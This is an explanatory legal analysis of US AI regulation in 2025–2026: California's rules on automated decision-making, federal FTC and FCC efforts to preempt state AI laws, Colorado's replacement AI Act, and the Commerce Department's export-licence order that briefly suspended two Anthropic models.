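Voters created the agency and gave it its powers in November 2020, when they approved Proposition 24, which expanded the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. The measure passed with 56% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*. The proposition put a five-member board in charge of the agency. The governor appoints the chair and one other member; the attorney general, a Senate committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Members may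 not take instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed them can remove them.

The official ballot text, *Text of Proposed Laws*, called for regulations on "access and opt-out rights" for "businesses' use of automated decisionmaking technology", including profiling. A business must answer an access request with meaningful information about the logic of the decision process and a description of the likely outcome for the person who made it.

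Another provision called for rules requiring businesses to carry out risk assessments if their use of personal information presents a significant risk to privacy or security. Businesses must weigh the benefits against the risks, with the goal of restricting or prohibiting uses whose risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. The measure also allowed any further regulations necessary to advance the Act's purposes.

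Proposition 24 did not define automated decision-making technology or mention AI. The Act defines profiling as automated processing of personal information to evaluate a person, for example by predicting their performance at work, health or interests. Software can profile people this way without making any decision.

### The 2024 draft

The California Privacy Protection Agency circulated a discussion draft in December 2023. Its *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), from the following July, broadly defined automated decisionmaking technology as any computerised processing of personal information used to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". The last phrase covered software that only advised a person. An early version of the rules, *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, gave the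 example of an employer who uses spreadsheet formulas to decide whom to dismiss.

According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the draft regulated three uses of the technology: making significant decisions about people, profiling them extensively, and training the technology itself. Significant decisions included whether to hire someone. Extensive profiling included monitoring people at work or in public places, and behavioural advertising. Businesses would have had to notify people before using the technology in these ways, and give them the right to opt out and to find out how it worked.

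The advertising rules covered a business's use of data from its own website or app. A grocer that offered pet-food discounts to customers who had bought pet food would have had to let them opt out. Businesses would also have had to assess the risks of training AI on personal information for certain purposes, such as generating deepfakes.

### The objections of 2025

The most detailed legal objection came from the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group known as CalChamber. CalChamber's *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), a comment filed in February, argued that the draft turned a limited privacy law into broad AI regulation. Its main points were:

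- A decision is not automated if a human can overturn it, so software that merely helps a person decide is outside the agency's power.
- Training a system involves no decision about any particular consumer.
- Voters had allowed people to opt out of advertising based on their activity across different businesses, but not of advertising based on a company's own dealings with its customers.
- The right of access requires a business to answer a request, which does not authorise a rule that it notify everyone in advance.
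- The statute creates no separate right to opt out of automated decisions. It only lets the agency explain how existing rights, such as the right to stop the sale of personal information, apply when a business uses the technology.

CalChamber also pointed out that California's legislature had considered bills on automated decisions in 2024 and failed to enact them. It said the agency was now trying to adopt the same policies by regulation.

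Eighteen members of the California Legislature told the agency in *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025) that it had no authority to regulate AI of any kind, under Proposition 24 or any other law. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025) reported that the lead signer later confirmed CalChamber had drafted the letter. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what legislators independently thought, and its signers were a small minority of the legislature's 120 members.

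Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board on 23 April. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* quotes him as saying the agency could carry out Proposition 24 "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". He also warned of substantial costs and unintended consequences.

Alastair Mactaggart, a critic on the agency's own board who had helped draft Proposition 24, said it was never meant to stop companies advertising to their own customers. At a board meeting on 4 April, Mactaggart warned that "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties" if the regulations passed, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025).

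### The reply from the statute

In *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to comments on the revised text, the agency answered the claim that its power covers only fully automated decisions. It noted that the statute refers to "automated decisionmaking technology, including profiling" and does not contain the word "solely". It also relied on its power to make further regulations that advance the Act's purposes. On AI, it said the Act protects personal information whatever technology a business uses to process it.

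Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer organisation, said the agency had "clear statutory authority" for the rules. An open letter published by the advocacy group TechEquity (2025) argued that the agency could also break the law by doing too little. Voters had instructed it to make these regulations, and the letter said some of the cuts under discussion would leave that instruction unfulfilled.

The legislators' claim was too broad. An employer that uses AI to reject job applicants based on their personal information is using automated decision-making technology in any ordinary sense. The agency's rules could cover this without Proposition 24 mentioning AI. The bills that failed in 2024 are also weak evidence of what voters authorised four years earlier.

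CalChamber's argument about the opt-out right is harder to answer, because the Act sets out its other opt-out rights in detail in their own sections but mentions this one only in a list of regulations to be made. However, consumers could already stop the sale of their information whether or not a business used automated technology, so the provision's words on opting out would add very little if they covered only existing rights. For that reason, the agency's reading is probably better, though a court could reasonably disagree.

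The draft's provisions on training and advertising had a weaker legal basis. The statute's provision on automated decisions refers to a business's "use" of the technology, and a company that is still training a system may not be using it to decide anything. The agency could more easily require a risk assessment for training, because its power to require assessments covers any risky processing of personal information. The statute's definition of profiling includes predicting a person's interests, which supports the agency's position on advertising. But voters had adopted a specific opt-out for advertising across businesses, and a court might well have refused to let the agency add a wider one.

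### What changed between the draft and the final text

The board agreed to most of the major cuts on 4 April, nearly three weeks before Newsom's letter, although his office had been raising concerns with staff for a year. The agency published the revised text on 9 May and made no further substantive changes before adopting it on 24 July. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains the revisions section by section. The main differences were:

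| Subject | November 2024 draft | Final regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Technology that makes a decision, or replaces or substantially facilitates human decision-making | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| AI | A definition of AI and specific provisions on it | No mention of AI, though AI systems can still meet the general definition |
| Uses that require notice, opt-out and access | Significant decisions, extensive profiling and training | Significant decisions only |
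| Significant decisions | A list that included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services | Finance and lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare |
| Advertising | An opt-out even from advertising based on activity on a business's own site | No opt-out under the automated-decision rules |
| Adverse decisions | A separate notice to the person affected | No separate notice |
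| Risk assessments | Abridged assessments filed with the agency | Summary information and a sworn statement, with full reports on request |

Under the new definition in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

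Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applications. If the software rejects low scorers automatically, both the draft and the final text apply. If a loan officer studies the score and the applicant's file and is free to approve the loan, the final text does not apply, but the draft would have if the score was a key factor. If the officer simply approves whatever the software recommends, the final text still applies, because this does not count as human involvement.

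Consumer and labour groups thought this left too large a gap. In a comment published by the privacy group EPIC, a coalition said the new definitions would make the rules meaningless to many Californians. Other commenters pointed to research showing that people rely too heavily on automated recommendations, even when they can reject them. The agency replied that reviewers must actually analyse the output, which requires enough time and resources. This may be hard to enforce, because the agency would need evidence of how carefully an employee had considered each case.

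A business can also avoid offering an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human, and further exceptions cover some decisions about hiring, admissions and the allocation of work.

The legislators had cited estimates that the original package would cost $3.5 billion in its first year and $1 billion a year for the next ten, and would initially eliminate 98,000 jobs. Those figures also covered cybersecurity audits and general risk assessments, so they overstate the cost of the rules on automated decisions alone. CalChamber, however, thought the agency had drastically underestimated the costs. The final version should be considerably cheaper because it covers fewer systems and decisions, requires less paperwork and gives businesses longer to comply.

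### How much of the narrowing the law required

The agency never conceded that the draft exceeded its powers. It said it had narrowed the definition to simplify compliance "at this time" and to bring the rules closer to privacy laws elsewhere, and that it might revisit the definition later. It left a future board free to try again, as the SEC did when it withdrew its proposal on predictive analytics.

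Even so, the cuts removed most of the provisions that were vulnerable in court. CalChamber had asked the agency to limit the opt-out to significant decisions made without human involvement, and the final text largely does. The agency also dropped the opt-outs for training and for advertising to a company's own customers. It kept a requirement to assess the risks of some training on personal information, which had a stronger legal basis. Deleting the word "AI" made less difference, since the rules still cover AI that makes significant decisions.

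Two of CalChamber's legal objections apply equally to the final text, which still requires businesses to notify people before using the technology and gives people a separate right to opt out of automated decisions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce repeated its earlier legal arguments against the revised version in its *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025).

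Cost and political pressure better explain several other changes. The limits of the agency's power do not explain why it removed insurance from the list or set later start dates, since an automated decision about insurance is as much a decision as one about a loan. On risk assessments, the final text arguably does less than voters asked for. Under Proposition 24, businesses should regularly submit a risk assessment to the agency, but they now have to submit only summary information unless the agency or the attorney general asks for the full report.

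Profiling raises a similar problem. The statute includes profiling within automated decision-making technology, and its definition of profiling does not require a decision. The final regulations cover profiling only when it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. This narrower scope makes the rules harder to challenge for doing too much, but it gives some support to TechEquity's argument that the agency could do too little.

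### Start dates and legal status

The state's Office of Administrative Law, which checks whether regulations have statutory authority, approved the package on 22 September 2025. Its approval does not prevent a court from striking the rules down. The main duties begin in stages, according to the regulations and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025):

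- **1 January 2026:** businesses must assess the risks before they start any new activity that the risk-assessment rules cover.
- **1 January 2027:** businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply with the rules on notice, opt-out and access.
- **31 December 2027:** businesses must have assessed any covered activities that began before 2026 and are still continuing.
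- **1 April 2028:** businesses must submit their first risk-assessment information. The largest must also certify their first cybersecurity audits, with later deadlines for smaller ones.

As of early December 2026, the regulations are in force, but the notice, opt-out and access duties for automated decisions don't take effect for a few more weeks. Nobody appears to have sued to overturn the regulations, despite Mactaggart's warning. Federal attempts to displace state AI laws could still affect them.

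CalChamber has sued the agency before, over the timing of its first regulations. In June 2023 a Sacramento court ordered the agency to wait a year before enforcing each new regulation, as CalChamber's *Sac Court* (2023) reported. An appeals court reversed the order in February 2024, and CalChamber (2024) asked the state Supreme Court to review the case. The dispute was about when the agency could enforce its rules, so it did not settle whether the agency has power over automated decisions. A business could still raise that question if the agency tries to enforce the new duties after January 2027.

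## The Federal Trade Commission and Federal Communications Commission on state AI laws

While California was narrowing its rules on automated decisions, the Trump administration was looking for ways to displace state AI laws altogether. Congress had declined to do it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump gave four agencies work to do:

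- The Justice Department had 30 days to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify state laws it considered onerous, including any that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communication by wire and radio, had to open a proceeding within 90 days of Commerce's list. It would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
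- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require such alterations.

Trump also asked White House advisers to draft a bill for a national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), three advocacy groups treat that request as a sign that the order's drafters knew the agencies could not preempt state laws themselves. The request is suggestive at most, since a president can ask for a new law while using existing powers.

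### The power an agency needs to displace state law

In the early 1980s the FCC wanted telephone companies to write off old equipment faster. It ordered states to use its accounting methods even when setting rates for local calls, arguing that slower state methods would frustrate its policy of encouraging competition. The Supreme Court ruled against the FCC in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) because the Communications Act denied it jurisdiction over service within a state. The Court held that an agency can preempt state law only while acting within power that Congress has given it, and that showing preemption would help its policy does not give an agency that power.

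A federal statute can also displace a conflicting state law without any action by an agency. The FTC argues that Congress's ban on deception already overrides some state AI laws in this way, so it presents any statement it issues as explaining an existing conflict. The FCC, by contrast, would have to rely on its own power to preempt.

### The FCC's inquiry

In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House recommended that the FCC examine whether state AI rules interfered with the agency's work. That September, before Trump's order, the FCC opened an inquiry into state and local rules that obstruct the building of communications networks, and asked whether state AI laws had that effect.

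The FCC was considering its power under section 253 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996 to open local telephone markets to competition. The section bars state and local requirements that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone's ability to provide a telecommunications service. If the FCC finds a violation after notice and comment, it must preempt the requirement as far as necessary. States may still protect public safety, service quality and consumers, as long as they treat competitors neutrally.

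Industry groups argued that state AI laws can obstruct telecommunications service. Carriers use AI to run their networks, for instance to predict faults, and a network that crosses state lines could have to satisfy several sets of rules. The FCC's long-standing test also helps the groups' case, because they would only have to show that a requirement materially inhibits a company's ability to compete, which falls well short of a ban.

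Twenty-three state attorneys general replied that AI lies outside the FCC's remit. The Communications Act's definitions support them for most AI products. The Act defines telecommunications as sending information that the user has chosen "without change in the form or content". A chatbot composes new text, so it fits better under the Act's definition of an information service, which covers generating and processing information. But Congress gave the FCC little power over information services. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules. The FCC had classified broadband as an information service, and the court reasoned that the agency cannot preempt state law where it has no power to regulate.

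The industry has a better argument about AI used inside the network, because the Act does not count software that manages a telecommunications system as an information service. If a state required a human to approve every change an AI system made to call routing, a carrier might well win a challenge under section 253. The carrier would have a poor case against a state law on AI in hiring, because that law would apply to it as an employer and would hardly stop it from carrying calls.

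TechFreedom (2025), a think tank that wants federal law to displace intrusive state AI laws, told the White House science office that courts would not let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) preempt state AI laws that do not directly affect communications networks. It said preemption "must come from Congress, not the FCC".

The disclosure standard in Trump's order has a similar weakness. It would apply to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not telecommunications carriers, so the FCC would need to find a provision that covers them. As of early December 2026, the FCC does not appear to have adopted a disclosure standard or used the inquiry to preempt any state AI law.

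### Colorado replaces its AI Act

In his order, Trump singled out Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 as a law that could "force AI models to produce false results". The Act required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Tech Policy Press pointed out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the Act did not expressly require anyone to build ideological bias into a model.

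No court ever ruled on the Act's merits. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general in federal court on constitutional grounds on 9 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making developers discriminate. Three days later, the court barred the attorney general from enforcing the Act until the state had finished making rules under it and the court had ruled on the challenge.

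Colorado repealed the Act and enacted a replacement on 14 May, before the court decided any of the constitutional claims. The new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated technology that materially influences decisions in fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care. Developers must give documentation to the businesses that use their systems, and those businesses must notify the people affected. The law also determines how courts divide fault between a developer and the business using its system when someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. A developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

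According to PPC Land, the April order also covers any law that amends the 2024 Act, so there is some doubt about whether the order affects the replacement. In any case, xAI and the Justice Department based their suits on the Constitution, so the suits did not test the FTC's argument about deception.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC published its response to Trump's order on 1 July 2026, almost four months after the deadline. Both of its commissioners voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement (FTC, 2026), and the comment period closed on 31 July. The Federal Register lists the notice as a proposal titled *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and the FTC does not appear to have finalized it as of early December 2026.

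Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Since 1983 the FTC has defined deception as a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. Its argument about AI starts from the premise that users expect accurate results that serve the purpose they asked for, because companies have marketed their systems as problem-solving tools built to produce the best output they can. It cites a finding that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI outputs without checking them.

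If a company then steers the system towards some other aim without telling users, the FTC considers this likely to be deceptive. Its example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". Ordinary errors do not count, because they come from the technology's limits, not from a choice to pursue another aim. The company's motive makes no difference. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) expressly applies this to companies that steer outputs to comply with state law, and gives Colorado's revised Act as an example.

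On preemption, the FTC concedes that the FTC Act "does not expressly preempt state law", but argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with section 5. It acknowledges that Colorado materially revised its law but thinks the new version raises many of the same concerns. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC worries that a developer who could be held liable for a customer's discriminatory use of its product may quietly alter the product's outputs to reduce the risk.

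Part of this is ordinary consumer protection, since the FTC can already bring a case against a company that advertises a system as doing one thing and deliberately builds it to do another. Bilal Sayyed, who used to run the FTC's policy planning office, agreed in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that a company's motive does not excuse deception. But Sayyed thought the FTC had inferred a single industry-wide promise from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which are too vague to be true or false. People who don't check an AI's answers are relying on it, but that doesn't show what they believe about the aims of its training.

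The FTC also accepts that AI systems normally balance several aims and that users often expect this. It exempts some refusals and cybersecurity limits from its theory. Sayyed objected that an undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from their request just as much as an answer that reflects an undisclosed aim of equity. The FTC would need evidence that users expect safety refusals but not answers that reflect equity aims.

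The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that generally favours uniform federal AI policy, pointed out that major providers already warn users about inaccurate outputs. This is a weaker answer to the FTC, because a warning about mistakes does not disclose that the developer has deliberately given the system another aim.

### Whether section 5 conflicts with state law

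Even if undisclosed steering is deceptive, the FTC has to show that a state law conflicts with section 5. Courts recognise two kinds of conflict. In impossibility preemption, a company cannot obey both laws. In obstacle preemption, it can obey both, but the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to achieve. Courts also presume against preemption in fields that states have traditionally regulated, including consumer protection.

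ICLE illustrates impossibility with *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), in which people injured by generic drugs had sued the manufacturers under state law for inadequate warnings. Federal law required the manufacturers to use the same label as the brand-name drug, so they could not strengthen the warning on their own. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the state claims. ICLE knew of no state AI law that puts companies in that position with respect to the FTC Act. A company might respond to a state law by secretly degrading its product, but the state would not have required it to do so.

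Arnold & Porter suggested that the FTC could argue obstacle preemption on the ground that state laws like Colorado's may pressure developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, making hidden steering more likely. This is the better of the FTC's two arguments, because it does not depend on a state law that demands deception. But the same reasoning would count against almost any state rule about a product, since almost any such rule gives the seller something to conceal, and Congress has let state consumer laws operate alongside the FTC Act for decades. The Supreme Court has also grown wary of claims based on a statute's broad purposes. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), Gorsuch wrote in a plurality opinion that judges must find such a purpose in the text and structure of the federal statute.

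The only case the FTC cites on preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline Co.* (1988), gives it little support. In that case the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law that required interstate gas pipeline companies to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF noted that Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over the wholesale gas trade, including tools for examining how pipelines were financed. Section 5 is a general ban on unfair and deceptive conduct, with no comparable scheme for AI.

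Attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia cited *Louisiana Public Service Commission* against the FTC in a comment filed by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), arguing that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted. The case is less decisive against the FTC than against the FCC, because the FTC can answer that it is only describing the effect of a statute Congress passed. But if the FTC is only giving its opinion of what section 5 does, that opinion adds no legal force, and a court will interpret section 5 for itself.

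When the FTC displaced state law in the 1980s, it used a binding rule, which banned certain harsh methods of collecting consumer debts that some states expressly allowed. Creditors sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule because the FTC had limited its effect on state law to direct conflicts, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. To make a similar rule about AI, the FTC would have to follow the procedure in section 18 of the FTC Act and specify which practices were deceptive. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that even a binding rule setting national standards for AI outputs would fail under the major questions doctrine.

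The FTC is right in its narrowest claim, that a state law requiring companies to lie to customers would conflict with section 5. But nobody has identified an AI law that requires this.

### A hiring tool adjusted for Colorado

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by how likely they are to stay for a year. The software learned from an employer's past records to mark down people with gaps in their work history, which lowers the ranking of many women who took time off to raise children. To reduce its risk of liability in Colorado, the company stops the software from using those gaps. In the company's tests, the share of top-ranked applicants who stay for a year falls from 80% to 78%.

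If the company keeps advertising the old 80% figure without disclosing the change, it may well be deceiving employers, and Colorado law would be no defence. The FTC would not need a new theory about AI to bring that case, because the figure is a specific claim that is no longer true.

Now suppose the company tells employers, in its advertising and beside each ranking, that the software ignores career gaps to reduce the risk of discrimination, and that this makes it slightly less accurate at predicting who will stay. Employers then know what they are buying, and the company does not have to undo the change. Colorado's law does not forbid this disclosure. Sayyed reached the same conclusion about the FTC's theory in general, arguing that section 5 penalises a mismatch between what a company represents and what it sells, so a company can follow the state's requirements and disclose that it has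 done so. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, by the law firm Steptoe, also finds this route to compliance in the FTC's own text.

So disclosure removes the conflict in this example, though the company would still have to decide how much to disclose. The FTC wants disclosures to be prominent and persistent, so a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough. Arnold & Porter thought it unclear whether a general statement that a system complies with anti-discrimination law would suffice. The FTC may also expect disclosure to the people on whom a business uses the system, in this case the applicants. The employer could include that disclosure in the notice Colorado already requires. If the FTC set its standard so high that no practical disclosure could meet it, the FTC itself would have created a serious problem for companies.

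Some adjustments don't require this trade-off. If past managers had simply been prejudiced against people with career gaps, removing the gaps could make the rankings more accurate. The attorneys general argued that correcting bias in training data often improves accuracy, and that customers expect the products they buy to comply with the law. On that view, a company deceives its customers if it sells a discriminatory hiring tool as a lawful way to screen applicants. EPIC (2026) also argued that ignoring state AI laws is more likely to be deceptive than obeying them.

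Disclosure would not make every adjustment lawful. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids changing the results of employment tests on the basis of race or sex. A state law that required a company to add points to women's scores might well be preempted, but by Title VII and not by the FTC Act.

### How a statement that binds nobody can change conduct

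A policy statement creates no new duty, so the FTC could punish a company only by proving that the company violated section 5. But an investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the threat of that cost can change what companies do even when the legal theory is weak. The FTC admitted that the line between bias and acceptable design may be hard to draw, which gives cautious companies a reason to avoid designs that come close to it.

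Lawyers began advising clients to respond to the statement while it was still a proposal. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance, but advises clients to review their AI tools, algorithms and disclosures carefully. Steptoe advised companies to consider whether complying with state AI laws could affect what users expect from their products.

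For a company that does business in Colorado, the cheapest safe course is probably to obey the state law and disclose any adjustment, because the state can impose penalties from January 2027, while the FTC has only outlined a theory. But a company already reluctant to test its system for discrimination can now cite the FTC's reasoning. EPIC warned that the threat of enforcement would discourage companies from following state AI laws.

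During the first Trump administration, the Justice Department renounced this use of guidance. TechFreedom (2026) quotes the department's commitment not to issue guidance that purports to create obligations for anyone outside the executive branch, including state governments, or to use guidance to coerce them.

The FCC lost an earlier case after trying to enforce a policy statement. In 2005 it published a set of internet principles and stressed that it was not adopting rules. Three years later, relying partly on those principles, it ruled that the cable company Comcast had violated federal policy by interfering with file-sharing traffic, and ordered it to make disclosures and submit to compliance requirements. A federal appeals court vacated the order in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), holding that statements of policy do not give an agency regulatory power. The FTC is better placed than the FCC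 was, because section 5 already makes deception unlawful. Even if a court rejected its preemption argument, the FTC could still win a case against a company that had misled its customers.

### Obstacles to a challenge in court

A company or state wanting to challenge the statement directly would probably have to wait. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an agency action is final, and therefore reviewable under the APA, only if the agency has finished making its decision and the action determines someone's rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. The proposal fails this test because the FTC can still change it. A final version could fail too, because the FTC would argue that it had only explained how it reads the law. Courts sometimes review guidance that an agency treats as binding in practice, so a challenge would become easier if FTC staff began treating every undisclosed state-law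 adjustment as a violation.

A free-standing ultra vires claim, which requires a specific statutory prohibition, looks no more promising. The closest thing to such a prohibition is section 18, which gives the FTC its only power under its Act to make rules about unfair or deceptive practices. But the same section expressly lets the FTC issue general statements of policy.

Critics may be able to sue sooner on free speech grounds. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices listing publications it considered objectionable for young people. It had no power to punish anyone, but distributors withdrew the books, and the Supreme Court held the practice unconstitutional. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the FTC's statement to those notices. The comparison would be stronger if the FTC started contacting particular companies about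 their models' political content. Winning on this ground would not settle whether section 5 can displace a state AI law.

That issue is more likely to reach a court through an enforcement case. After January 2027 Colorado could sue a company under its new law, and the company could argue that section 5 preempts the law. The Justice Department could also sue the state. The FTC's opinion would not bind the judge in either case. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected a drug regulator's view that federal labelling rules preempted state lawsuits. Under that decision, a court gives weight to an agency's account of a conflict between state and federal law according to how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is. The FTC's account is only a few sentences long and does not identify a provision of Colorado's law that requires deception.

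## The Commerce Department's order suspending two AI models

While the FTC was preparing a non-binding statement, the Commerce Department took two AI models off the market with a letter to their developer, Anthropic. The company had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

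On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered most foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it received the letter at 5:21 pm Washington time. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer that night.

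According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and exposed only what other public models could find, so it did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

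After two weeks of talks, Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and let its own foreign employees use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 remained restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement, he withdrew it for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then it had added a new safeguard and promised the government earlier access to future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

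### Licences, letters and deemed exports

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* describes the president's authority under the Act as broad and notes that the Act, unlike earlier export statutes, has no expiry date. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed the reporting duty for large AI models in 2024, administers the Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

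Most items can leave the United States without a licence. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Bureau lists sensitive items under numbered categories. It can also require a licence for an unlisted item if there is too great a risk that the buyer will use it for something like weapons development.

The Bureau's fastest tool is a private "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that a named export now needs a licence and takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China and often before it issued a public rule. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler,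 who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

A company can apply for permission under a licence requirement, so the requirement is not formally a ban. But a company that exports while it waits for permission breaks the law, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in his letter.

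He cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows the Bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before.

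Both powers require an export or a similar transfer. Under the Act, "export" includes sending or transmitting an item out of the United States in any manner. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. If an American chip company shows controlled designs to a Brazilian engineer at its factory in Arizona, the law treats the company as having exported the designs to Brazil.

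The regulations define release by what the foreign person learns. A company releases technology if it discusses the technology with the person or lets them inspect something that reveals it. When the Bureau revised the definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

### Whether a user of a hosted model receives anything controlled

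Fable 5 is a hosted model, meaning it runs on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners and customers use it over the internet. Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for lawyers, had been using it to develop its product. Some of the company's developers were Canadians working from Canada. They sent requests to the model and received its answers, but never its weights or source code.

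The main objection to the order is that if the controlled item is the model, and the model stays where it is, Anthropic has neither sent it abroad nor revealed how it works. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange with the model as a release. Tech Policy Press similarly argued that Congress and the Bureau designed export controls for separate transfers of an identifiable item, which poorly describes a service that people can use continuously from anywhere.

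The Bureau's own advisory opinions support the objection. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that giving customers remote access to software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026.

Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026 that would let the Bureau regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. They argue that the bill would be unnecessary if the Bureau already had that power. This is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because one chamber's vote in 2026 is a poor guide to what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

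The objection doesn't defeat the whole order. If Anthropic had sent a copy of the weights to a server in Canada, it would have exported them in the ordinary sense. An employee on a work visa who handles the weights directly probably receives controlled technology too. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. But a control limited to weights would not have restricted Fable 5's customers, and it would have barred some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

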